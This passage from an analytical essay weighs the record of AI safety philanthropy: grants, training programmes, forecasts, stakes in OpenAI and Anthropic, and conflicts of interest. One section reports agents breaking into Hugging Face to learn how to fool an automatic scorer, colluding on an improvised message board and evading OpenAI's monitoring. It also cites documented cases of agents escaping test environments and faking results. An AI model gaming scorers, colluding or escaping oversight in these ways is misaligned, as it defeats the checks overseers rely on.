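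The study led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Less than a year earlier, the group had pushed its dates back and put superintelligence at around 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported, so a funder that rebuilt its budget after each update would have reversed course within months.

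Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below half. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. Inside OpenAI, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, well short of 27 hours. But the share was 23 per cent in March, so it doubled in seven months even on messy work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That limits what we can infer about other kinds of work, but AI research consists largely of programming.

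Emily Oehlsen, who runs Coefficient Giving's grants on AI and biosecurity, wrote in September that she was moving faster because of rapid progress in AI, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of AI. The prospect of new donors was another reason, as it was for the increase for GiveWell. One person besides the lead investigator can now approve a typical grant. Her team approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. She still thought most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off, and only one team plans specifically for the next few years.

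### What speed leaves open

Progress since 2021 bears mainly on Carlsmith's first two claims, that people can build such systems and will want to. If both are now certain, his estimates for the other four give a total of 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent. Faster progress could raise that total only by changing one of those four estimates.

Those four are as contested as ever. If alignment being so hard and a failure growing into permanent loss of control each have a probability of 20 per cent, the total falls to 2.5 per cent. If each has a probability of 80 per cent, it rises to 40 per cent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are evidence that AI systems sometimes enter places without permission, but they caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and a break-in during a test is little evidence of whether people could stop a more capable system. Nobody has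 a measure of that comparable to the time horizon. Faster progress does matter indirectly, since it leaves less time to find and fix faults.

### How the numbers move the money

On the earlier arithmetic, $1 billion of AI grants saves as many lives as GiveWell's programmes if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. For the forecasts above, that means removing these shares of the danger:

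| Chance of extinction from AI | Share $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 1 part in 150 |
| 3% (median AI specialist) | 1 part in 1,200 |
| 10% (Carlsmith's steps, updated, if the catastrophe were extinction) | 1 part in 4,000 |

AI grants could still be justified even at the superforecasters' figure, but they would have to be eight times as effective as at the specialists' figure. Shorter timelines strengthen the case for these grants among donors who count only people alive today, because a catastrophe in 2030 would kill nearly all of those people, while one in 2090 would kill relatively few of them. Timelines matter less to longtermists, who expect most of the loss to fall in later centuries in either case.

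Donors who want measured results have little reason to change their giving in response to the forecast date or probability of extinction. A 10 per cent chance of extinction lowers the expected value of a bed net by at most a tenth, which is well within the error of GiveWell's estimates. A near date should still lead them to favour programmes that work this year over, say, a vaccine that will take 15 years to reach anyone.

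For a funder that divides its money between worldviews, how soon it expects transformative AI mostly affects the timing of what it funds. If there is a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, a training scheme that pays off in five still keeps about 70 per cent of its value, even if everything it produces after that arrival is worthless. The funder therefore has reason to add quick projects but little reason to cancel slow ones. A higher probability of catastrophe affects the division of the whole budget, because it raises the stakes under one worldview and strengthens the case for giving that worldview a larger share.

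Tallinn already thought the danger large enough in 2011 to put it first, so a higher estimate of the risk would hardly change the share he gives to it. An earlier expected date would change what he funds. Research that needs ten years can't help with a system due in 2027, but a speed limit might. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause for much the same reason.

Critics of donor power take a low probability of catastrophe from superintelligence to mean that philanthropists have drawn talent away from harms that AI is already doing. A high probability makes public control more urgent in their view, but if superintelligence is also near, governments have little time to hire their own specialists and will depend on people donors have already trained.

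## What the AI grants have achieved

A grant helps only if it makes a catastrophe less likely, and the changes in risk that would justify these grants are too small to measure. Funders instead count outputs such as papers and tests, follow the careers of the people they trained, and check whether companies or governments have used the work. They have only arguments to show that this use lowers the risk.

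Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes much the same point to founders who apply for money. It says that a charity has no rising revenue to show that something is working, that experts disagree about basic assumptions, and that avoiding a catastrophe is "nearly impossible to measure".

### MATS

The training programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) places aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger traces it to a $250,000 grant in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with a Stanford initiative on existential risk. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.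 Berger disclosed that his wife had joined its staff in December.

Nobody had planned MATS when the first grant, of $250,000, was made in 2019. It appears to be the grant that Good Ventures describes in *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, for student research and a speaker series run by two teachers of a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". Open Philanthropy later made three grants specifically for MATS, totalling $195,000. The story supports Berger's view that small, loose grants to promising people can lead to something large. But the first $250,000 does not account for the whole programme, since many later grants also paid for it.

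The career figures have improved as MATS has collected more of them. In a 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 72 responded, or 46 per cent. Of these, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Together they make up 78 per cent of respondents, but the share of all alumni working in alignment could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

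MATS also followed 36 people who had stayed on for extra months of research in 2024. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations and 17 per cent had no job. In late 2025 MATS reported that 80 per cent of those who had graduated before 2025 were in the field. More than 200 alumni were at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, and a tenth had co-founded an organisation that was still active.

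These are good careers, but MATS turns away more than nine applicants in ten, so it picks people who were likely to do well anyway. Among alumni who answered a survey question about their publications, 78 per cent thought the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed without the programme. That figure includes people who were unsure, and alumni who are grateful to the programme are not neutral judges. One reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, would not exist without MATS, while another thought he would have become a better engineer by staying in his old job.

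### A larger field

The number of people working full-time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The number of technical researchers doubled to 600, and the number of people in policy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The totals are rough because the author guessed the size of each group from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Commenters thought the figures for the AI companies were too low and those for early years too high, so the field may have grown faster than this.

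Companies and governments, rather than donors, paid for part of the growth. The author's tables list about 110 people at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and 135 at the British, European and American government bodies. Together they make up more than a fifth of the field, although some had come through MATS or similar programmes. One commenter estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. At those rates, safety researchers could double in number and still become a smaller share of everyone working on AI.

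### Work that others have used

Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million in 2024 on tests of what AI agents can do. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. Developers need such tests to know when they need stronger safeguards, although testing alone does not make a model safer.

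After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at the company and took no payment. Cotra had previously managed Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that were exchanging messages on an improvised board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned.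 Press reports had mostly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. A company that believed those reports might have locked away the answers and left the agents with the same reason to attack.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, which is good evidence that the assessment was used. But the investigators were limited, because they concentrated on July 7 to 13 and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text. They stated that they had noted any redactions important to their conclusions.

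The incident also shows how far research can be from practice. Redwood is a pioneer of AI control, safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to get around them. But Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that the company learned of the breach about a week late. METR has since documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping test environments or faking results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

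Coefficient cited the investigation when it announced its latest grant to Redwood. At about the same time, it gave Epoch AI $68 million, more than double what it had given the group over the previous four years. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. Coefficient calls Epoch "a public source of truth" on where AI is heading. Journalists use Epoch's data, and Berger cited its index of AI capabilities when he explained why he now expected progress to stay fast. Epoch has therefore changed at least one important reader's mind. But better forecasts reduce the danger only if they change what somebody does, and investors who want to build AI faster can use them just as easily.

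Among recipients of policy grants, the RAND Corporation has the most definite claim to a result. Its chief executive said its work had informed export controls. People disagree about whether those controls make catastrophe less likely.

Policy went badly overall in 2024. The governor of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing a model. The Senate's closed forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation that year. Berger had not foreseen how well organised the opposition to safety rules would become, and he wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by going too far. The first version of the California bill had turned some thoughtful people against regulation. If he is right, some policy work did harm but would still have counted as output in a tally of reports and meetings.

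### Disappointment and the 2025 call for proposals

Coefficient's grants for technical safety research more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million. Berger thought the 2024 total had been too low and that his organisation was "now playing catchup". It had struggled to hire senior people who could judge technical proposals. Cotra had moved on to tracking AI progress and planning for an early arrival of transformative AI, and Coefficient had looked for an experienced outsider to replace her but failed to find one. Peter Favaloro took over late in the year.

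The other reason was disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, which Berger did not name. MIRI, which Open Philanthropy had supported after years of doubt, is a plausible example. The field growth analysis records that MIRI's technical research ended in 2024 and lists MIRI as an advocacy group from that year. The two projects from the 2015 competition that fell short of expectations are a smaller but better documented case.

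Berger later believed that his organisation had drawn the wrong lesson from its disappointment. In 2016, researchers had to reason about dangerous systems that did not exist. By 2024 they could test on a real model the prediction that it would try to avoid being shut down, for example, and then try out a remedy. The results of the early grants were therefore a poor guide to what later ones would achieve, and even a perfect evaluation of them would have led Open Philanthropy to spend too little.

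Favaloro's team published a detailed call for proposals in early 2025 that set out the research it most wanted and offered at least $40 million. The organisation also simplified its approval process for the call. Researchers knew what to propose, and staff could compare similar applications instead of investigating each idea from scratch. By the end of the year the organisation had made more than 200 technical grants, averaging under $800,000 each. The rise shows there was demand for the money. It is too early to know whether the research was better than the work that disappointed Berger.

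### Larger and faster in 2026

A single grant in 2026 exceeded the total for technical grants in 2025. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation, Resolution, was founded in June and announced the $160 million grant in the second week of July. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up the mathematics and careful experiments behind alignment, because AI companies advance much faster than academic research does. It will get $108 million in any case, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions protect Coefficient from paying for unused offices and chips, but they concern growth, so Resolution could meet them without discovering anything. Its stated aim is either to make progress towards alignment or to find out why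 it is hard. That is sensible, since a proof that some method cannot work would be valuable, but it means few results would clearly count as failure.

In September Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find people who would start more such organisations. It recruits through talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals, as Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* explains. Founders can apply at three levels:

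| Stage | Grant | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an idea | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| Launching an organisation | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
| Scaling up | $20 million to over $200 million | not fixed |

A strong applicant may go straight to a short pitch meeting and get a decision soon afterwards. If the work goes well, the founder can ask for the next level of funding within three months.

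Astral Codex Ten reports that Jacob Tsimerman, whose grant took 12 days, hopes to have 10 to 30 mathematicians at his institute by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027. MATS took several years to reach that size.

### The hazard of speed

Quick decisions produce more bad grants, and how much that matters depends on whether bad grants do harm or only waste money. Suppose careful staff make 50 grants a year, of which 35 are good and 15 bad, while hurried staff make 100, of which 60 are good and 40 bad. If bad grants only waste money and there is plenty of it, the hurried staff do much better. If each bad grant does as much harm as a good one does good, both groups achieve the equivalent of 20 good grants. Making grants quickly is therefore safer in mathematics than in lobbying, where a clumsy campaign can create lasting opponents.

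Funding can also grow faster than the number of researchers. If funding triples in a year while the number of researchers grows by 25 per cent, spending per researcher rises to 2.4 times its previous level. Some of that will buy computing power, which many experiments need. Some will go on higher salaries, which help the field if they attract people from AI companies, but much less if safety groups only bid against each other. Resolution already pays well above nonprofit norms. It expects AI to do part of the research, so a shortage of researchers may limit it less than it limited earlier groups.

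Coefficient's staff now encourage groups they trust to bring them bigger plans. This can free a cautious director to do more. But it also weakens a useful check, because applicants who know the funder wants larger budgets have less reason to say their current one is enough. Coefficient says it still turns down many good proposals and does not think every organisation should grow.

Funders can best address these worries by committing money in stages, as Tailwind does for new founders. If a founder fails with $1 million, the funder loses little and learns something. Resolution received a guaranteed $108 million without such a trial. Irving's experience reduces the risk. Resolution also believes superintelligence could arrive within a few years, in which case a two-year pilot might use up most of the time available. If that forecast is wrong, the case for the grant is much weaker.

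### Would somebody else have paid?

The British government set up its AI institute in 2023, and AI companies now employ their own safety teams. Some of the work that donors funded earlier would probably have happened later without their money, so the effect of those grants was to make it happen sooner.

A head start on research matters more if transformative AI arrives soon. Suppose a donor began a line of research in 2021 that a government would otherwise have begun in 2024. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, there will have been seven years of work instead of four, a gain of 75 per cent. If it arrives in 2058, there will have been 37 years instead of 34, a gain of only 9 per cent.

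Donors add most when they fund work whose value depends on independence from AI companies, and least when they fund research that makes products more reliable, which companies have good reasons to pay for themselves. OpenAI would have investigated the attack without METR and Redwood, and it also hired the security firm CrowdStrike. But only someone else could fund an assessment by people who take no money from OpenAI. Governments could pay for such assessments, and donors might then be able to stop.

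Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues that without such training programmes, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails, and organisations would struggle to grow even with extra money. This is plausible, but mentors would be most likely to answer emails from the strongest applicants.

### Did the grants staff the AI companies?

Some MATS alumni went on to make AI more capable. MATS identified three from its early programmes, two of whom were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. If all three are counted, they make up 4 per cent of respondents, or one for every 19 who were doing alignment work. The ratio is higher in MATS's later career data, at about one to eight.

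At that ratio, the programme does harm on balance only if one capabilities researcher increases the risk by more than eight safety researchers reduce it. That is unlikely because far fewer people work on safety. If companies employ, say, 10,000 people to improve AI, one more increases their number by 0.01 per cent, while one more safety researcher increases the safety field by about 0.09 per cent. Some of the people who joined Anthropic might also have done so without MATS.

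Career statistics can count the people who work on AI safety, but they cannot settle whether that work reduces the risk from superintelligence. A researcher on a company's safety team may find a way to make models follow instructions more faithfully, which makes them safer to use and also easier to sell. People who think today's methods will fail for superintelligence believe such work brings the danger closer, while those who expect the methods to improve along with the models think it is exactly what the grant was for.

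Donors are now trying to recruit people away from AI companies. Coefficient especially wants Tailwind's founders to come from the leading ones, where safety staff can earn millions of dollars a year. Berger does not intend to match that, but he has considered raising pay.

### Compared with malaria nets

In the letter, Berger credits Coefficient's grants to well-tested health programmes with saving over 100,000 lives. That number is an estimate, but researchers have measured most of the steps behind it. AI grants can also be traced to trained researchers and published results, but there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the grants. There are a few examples of companies using the results, but no one has measured how this affected the risk from superintelligence.

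The lack of a visible effect is hardly evidence that the grants have failed, because even a great success would be almost invisible. Suppose AI safety work cut the risk of catastrophe over the next decade from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, an enormous success. The chance of getting through the decade safely would rise from 90 per cent to 95 per cent. Someone who began by thinking that this success and no effect were equally likely should raise the probability of success only to about 51 per cent after ten safe years, so those years would not justify giving the funders credit.

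Funders could, however, measure the middle steps. MATS rejects many applicants who narrowly miss a place, and it could find out what they did next. If 80 per cent of fellows and 60 per cent of the near misses ended up in the field, each 100 places would have added about 20 people, rather than 80. The comparison would miss any special benefit to the few most talented fellows, who may matter most, but it would cost little and would not require turning away anyone a mentor wanted.

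Coefficient has studied MATS's impact in some detail but has not published the results. Kidd would welcome a "GiveWell for AI safety", but he doubts that it could easily hire people with enough expertise, since the grantmakers themselves are struggling to find them. His concern is fair when the task is judging which research will matter for superintelligence. Finding out where the rejected applicants work now takes much less expertise, and a funder committing over $1 billion a year can afford to do it.

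## Grants to and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

Donors with ties to effective altruism have also directly funded two of the companies that build the most capable AI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were among Anthropic's first investors. If the money sped up these companies' work, it may have brought forward the risk from superintelligence, which the same donors were funding others to reduce.

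### A board seat for $30 million

OpenAI was a nonprofit a little over a year old when it approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

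Open Philanthropy's staff knew of only two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were clearly trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and were advancing the field. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, they thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. They also hoped that a partnership would make safety research more respectable and create good jobs in it. At its launch OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous if some breakthroughs had to stay secret. By the time of the grant, the staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though new ones would not have surprised them.

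At the end of the grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also explained on the page that its staff relied largely on their technical advisers to judge which organisations were at the frontier. Because two of those advisers worked for the grant's recipient, readers could discount that judgement, but they had no more independent one to use instead.

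Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He doubted that OpenAI needed the money, since its original backers had pledged up to $1 billion. He argued that OpenAI instead gained an endorsement from a funder known for worrying about AI. If he was right, the grant could have sped OpenAI up by reassuring cautious researchers who might otherwise have stayed away, even if the money made no difference.

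### What the seat achieved

Open Philanthropy planned to review whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". There is little public evidence that bears on this. Moskovitz has said that Karnofsky kept room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. A user of the EA Forum remembered Ajeya Cotra saying that Karnofsky's board seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing. This carries little weight because it is a secondhand memory of a claim by the funder's own employee, although real changes might well have stayed confidential.

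Karnofsky was on the board in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit company and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. He did not keep OpenAI out of a commercial race, if that was his hope. He left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to start Anthropic, and he supported Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, as his replacement.

In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. She later said they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). Within days Altman was back and Toner was leaving the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but OpenAI's employees and investors had enough power to reverse the decision. Because the directors could not enforce their most important decision, the seat had probably been less valuable than it looked for some time, though some people in the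 movement think the grant lost its value when the seat was lost.

Christiano, who has a long record in alignment research, has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Someone with that background therefore has a vote there again, but this time no donor's grant secured the seat.

### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) listed Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt as other investors. The Swiss funder now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested.

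NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, while Forbes India describes the investment as his own. Forbes India's version is more likely, because he and Tuna later moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle, which would have been odd if a nonprofit had already owned them.

Tallinn said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". According to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, he asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capital firms first, so that Tallinn's money would replace another investor's rather than add to the total. He did not take a board seat, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of the Singularity Institute, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy.

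A second round in 2022 raised $580 million. Bankman-Fried led it, and Anthropic also listed his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the investors, along with Tallinn. FTX bought about $500 million of shares, four times as much as the whole first round had raised. The money greatly increased Anthropic's research budget, but the shares carried no votes, so they gave FTX little influence over how Anthropic spent it.

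### Beside what came later

| Money raised by Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| First round, 2021 | $124 million |
| Second round, 2022 | $580 million |
| All capital raised by June 30, 2026 | $141.1 billion |
| Share offering and private placement, November 2026 | $107.3 billion |

The $141.1 billion figure comes from Anthropic's prospectus, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The first two rounds together make up 0.5 per cent of it. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more. Google already owned roughly 14 per cent of the company, and Amazon's share was probably somewhat larger. Chipmakers and technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, supplied another $26 billion when Anthropic went public, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

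These proportions don't show how much the early money mattered, because a start-up that fails to raise its first $124 million never gets the chance to raise billions. The money's importance depends on whether someone else would have invested in 2021. Tallinn is sure someone would have. He thinks that well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising money and that Anthropic could have gotten the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. In his view, the founders just didn't want investors who cared mainly about profit to shape their early strategy. One of his critics came to accept that venture firms would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars.

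The FTX money is harder to dismiss. It made up about 70 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds, and it came before ChatGPT set off the general rush to invest in AI. Another large investor, Google, had put in $300 million by April 2023, so without FTX, Anthropic might have spent part of a year with a smaller budget and fewer chips.

Moskovitz makes a similar defence of the OpenAI grant. OpenAI already existed, and he thinks it would have turned to investors sooner, or asked its original donors for more, if Open Philanthropy had declined. A critic on the forum compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. A laboratory with $100 million would then have a 63 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million would raise it to 73 per cent. For a laboratory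 with access to $1 billion, the chance would already be above 99.9 per cent, and the extra money would add almost nothing. Moskovitz called it a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, through many funding rounds, and had seen investors pay high prices for a good story and modest progress. The disagreement is mainly about how easily OpenAI could have found the next $30 million.

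### Faster, or safer?

Those who think the investments did harm first argue that a third strong laboratory increases competition. It gives the other two a reason to hurry, hires engineers, attracts capital and shows investors that a new company can catch up. Anthropic's prospectus supports part of this argument. As Mowshowitz reads it, the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Such a plan seems ill suited to slowing the race.

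Supporters reply that others would have built dangerous AI anyway, and that it is better if some of the people building it are cautious. They also argue that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their faults, and that a company with customers can show that safeguards are affordable. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. Anthropic later refused to relax its limits on military use, which led to a government contracting dispute and a court fight.

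Both arguments can be true, so it matters which effect is larger. Suppose each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's existence brought dangerous AI forward by six months. Its research and example would then have to lower the risk by 0.6 points to offset the harm. If the early investors raised the chance that Anthropic would exist by only 10 percentage points, their share of the harm would be 0.06 points, and they would need a share of the benefit equally large to offset it. If an investor argues that somebody else would have paid, that removes most of their credit for Anthropic's safety work as well as most of their blame for the race.

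Even if that argument is right, Tallinn's investment has one benefit: his policy is to spend the profit on AI safety, whereas a venture firm's clients would have kept it. He paid $60 million over the two rounds, and Ámbito put his holding at $21 billion on the first day of trading in November 2026. This is the easiest effect of his investment to see, but it may come late. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, large holders cannot sell freely for up to a year, and Tallinn concedes that his approach works badly if transformative AI arrives very soon.

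Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn talked to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares before investing, and he hesitated because he also worried about signaling approval. He still does not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused.

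His investment disappointed him as a way of steering the company. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in 2023, after Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He still considered Anthropic much more careful than its competitors but was not sure anyone should be doing what it did. Investors like him have even less power today. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, and that a trust meant to protect the company's mission elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

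### What would separate the two accounts

Some of the evidence probably exists in private files. If Amodei collected venture offers in 2021, as Tallinn asked him to, those offers would show whether the first round gave Anthropic money it could not have raised from venture investors. Board minutes from 2017 to 2021 would show what Karnofsky changed at OpenAI. Internal plans at OpenAI and Google would be the best test of acceleration, because they could show whether managers moved up a release or a larger training run in response to Anthropic.

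Safety practices are easier to observe, but their causes are harder to establish. Several of Anthropic's rivals now have safety frameworks like its own, which its supporters call a race to the top. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that the companies may all have been responding to the same pressure from regulators. Stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence would be a rival that copied a costly safeguard before any government had asked for it, and whose staff said at the time that Anthropic was the reason. The military dispute showed that Anthropic would keep its limits even when they hurt the company, but it would show an improvement in practice across the industry only if it also led other companies to keep similar limits.

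On present evidence, the first Anthropic round probably changed the pace of AI very little. That is less clear for the FTX investment, because of its size, and for the OpenAI grant, because it helped OpenAI's reputation.

### Conflicts of interest

Tuna and Moskovitz own no part of OpenAI. Forbes put their Anthropic shares at about $500 million in November 2025. That was between 2 and 3 per cent of Moskovitz's fortune and the Good Ventures endowment combined. They had moved the shares into a non-profit vehicle early that year, and Tuna said they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Since the transfer, they cannot profit personally from the shares. But the vehicle will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so anyone hoping for that money still has a reason to want the company to succeed.

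Tallinn is far more exposed. On the first day of trading, Anthropic shares made up about 94 per cent of his estimated net worth of $22.4 billion. Yet he funds campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, which would hurt Anthropic badly if they succeeded. His case shows that a donor can act against a financial interest, but officials and grantees still need to know about such interests because they cannot predict which donors will do so.

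Karnofsky's position has changed the most. He was leading Open Philanthropy's work on AI when his wife, Daniela Amodei, became Anthropic's president, so he was choosing grants on AI policy while his household had an interest in a company that the policy would affect. Leaving OpenAI's board resolved a separate conflict but left this one in place. He now works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models grow more capable. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Amodei's disclosed holding includes stock options and share awards that belong to him. The whole holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although she and the other founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

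People who give shares to charity can keep some power over the company. According to the prospectus, Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds.

The conflict of interest that is hardest to remove affects the people who check the companies' work. Karnofsky's revised policy recommends outside reviewers for safety claims and requires that they have no financial interest in Anthropic. But he has also written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best suited to the job, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Suppose a reviewer gets $4 million of its $10 million income from Anthropic employees. It owns no shares, so it meets the requirement, but a harsh report could cost it 40 per cent of its income.

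Conflicts can also arise when a nonprofit reviews a competitor of a company its donors have invested in. Redwood Research took no payment for examining OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, but Coefficient is one of its largest donors. The couple who provide most of Coefficient's money set aside shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, for their philanthropy. Nothing suggests that this affected the findings, though an accountant with the same ties would have to turn the job down. Transformer, which has reported on these conflicts, has a similar one, as it discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

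Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The charge is difficult to test, because a grantmaker can have honest doubts about a campaign that also threatens the value of its donors' shares. Critics have a better argument that owning shares may influence which advice donors find persuasive. Karnofsky favours measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. That advice may be sound, but shareholders also have a financial reason to prefer it.

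Disclosure is the usual safeguard, and Open Philanthropy's 2017 page on its OpenAI grant was exceptionally frank. But disclosure works best when readers can consult somebody without the same ties, and few people in AI safety lack them. Reviewers could publish the share of their income that comes from people who hold stock in the companies they assess, and cap it at, say, a tenth. Donors could also pay several years' support in advance, so that they could not withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

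## Dependence on a few fortunes

An AI safety group that loses a donor by publishing an unwelcome report has few other funders to turn to. According to Manifund's November figures, Coefficient Giving accounted for $409 million of the $566 million given in 2025, or 72 per cent. It is expected to give $1 billion in 2026, which is 54 per cent of the expected total of $1.85 billion.

AI safety funding in 2025 was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equal-sized funders, and that number should rise to about 3 in 2026. The number is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares, a sum economists often use to measure concentration.

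Nearly half of the fall in Coefficient's share comes from the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million. Without it, the share for 2026 would be 62 per cent. Double counting makes the field look less concentrated than it is, since some of Coefficient's money appears again under other funders' names. Several grantmakers can also draw on one fortune. With the OpenAI Foundation included, adding the $29 million that Moskovitz was to pay through the Survival and Flourishing Fund raises the 2026 share to 56 per cent. Some of Coefficient's money comes from other donors, but so far they have given mostly to global health.

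The field has already lost one large funder to fraud, and another has changed its mind about part of what it supported.

### The FTX Future Fund

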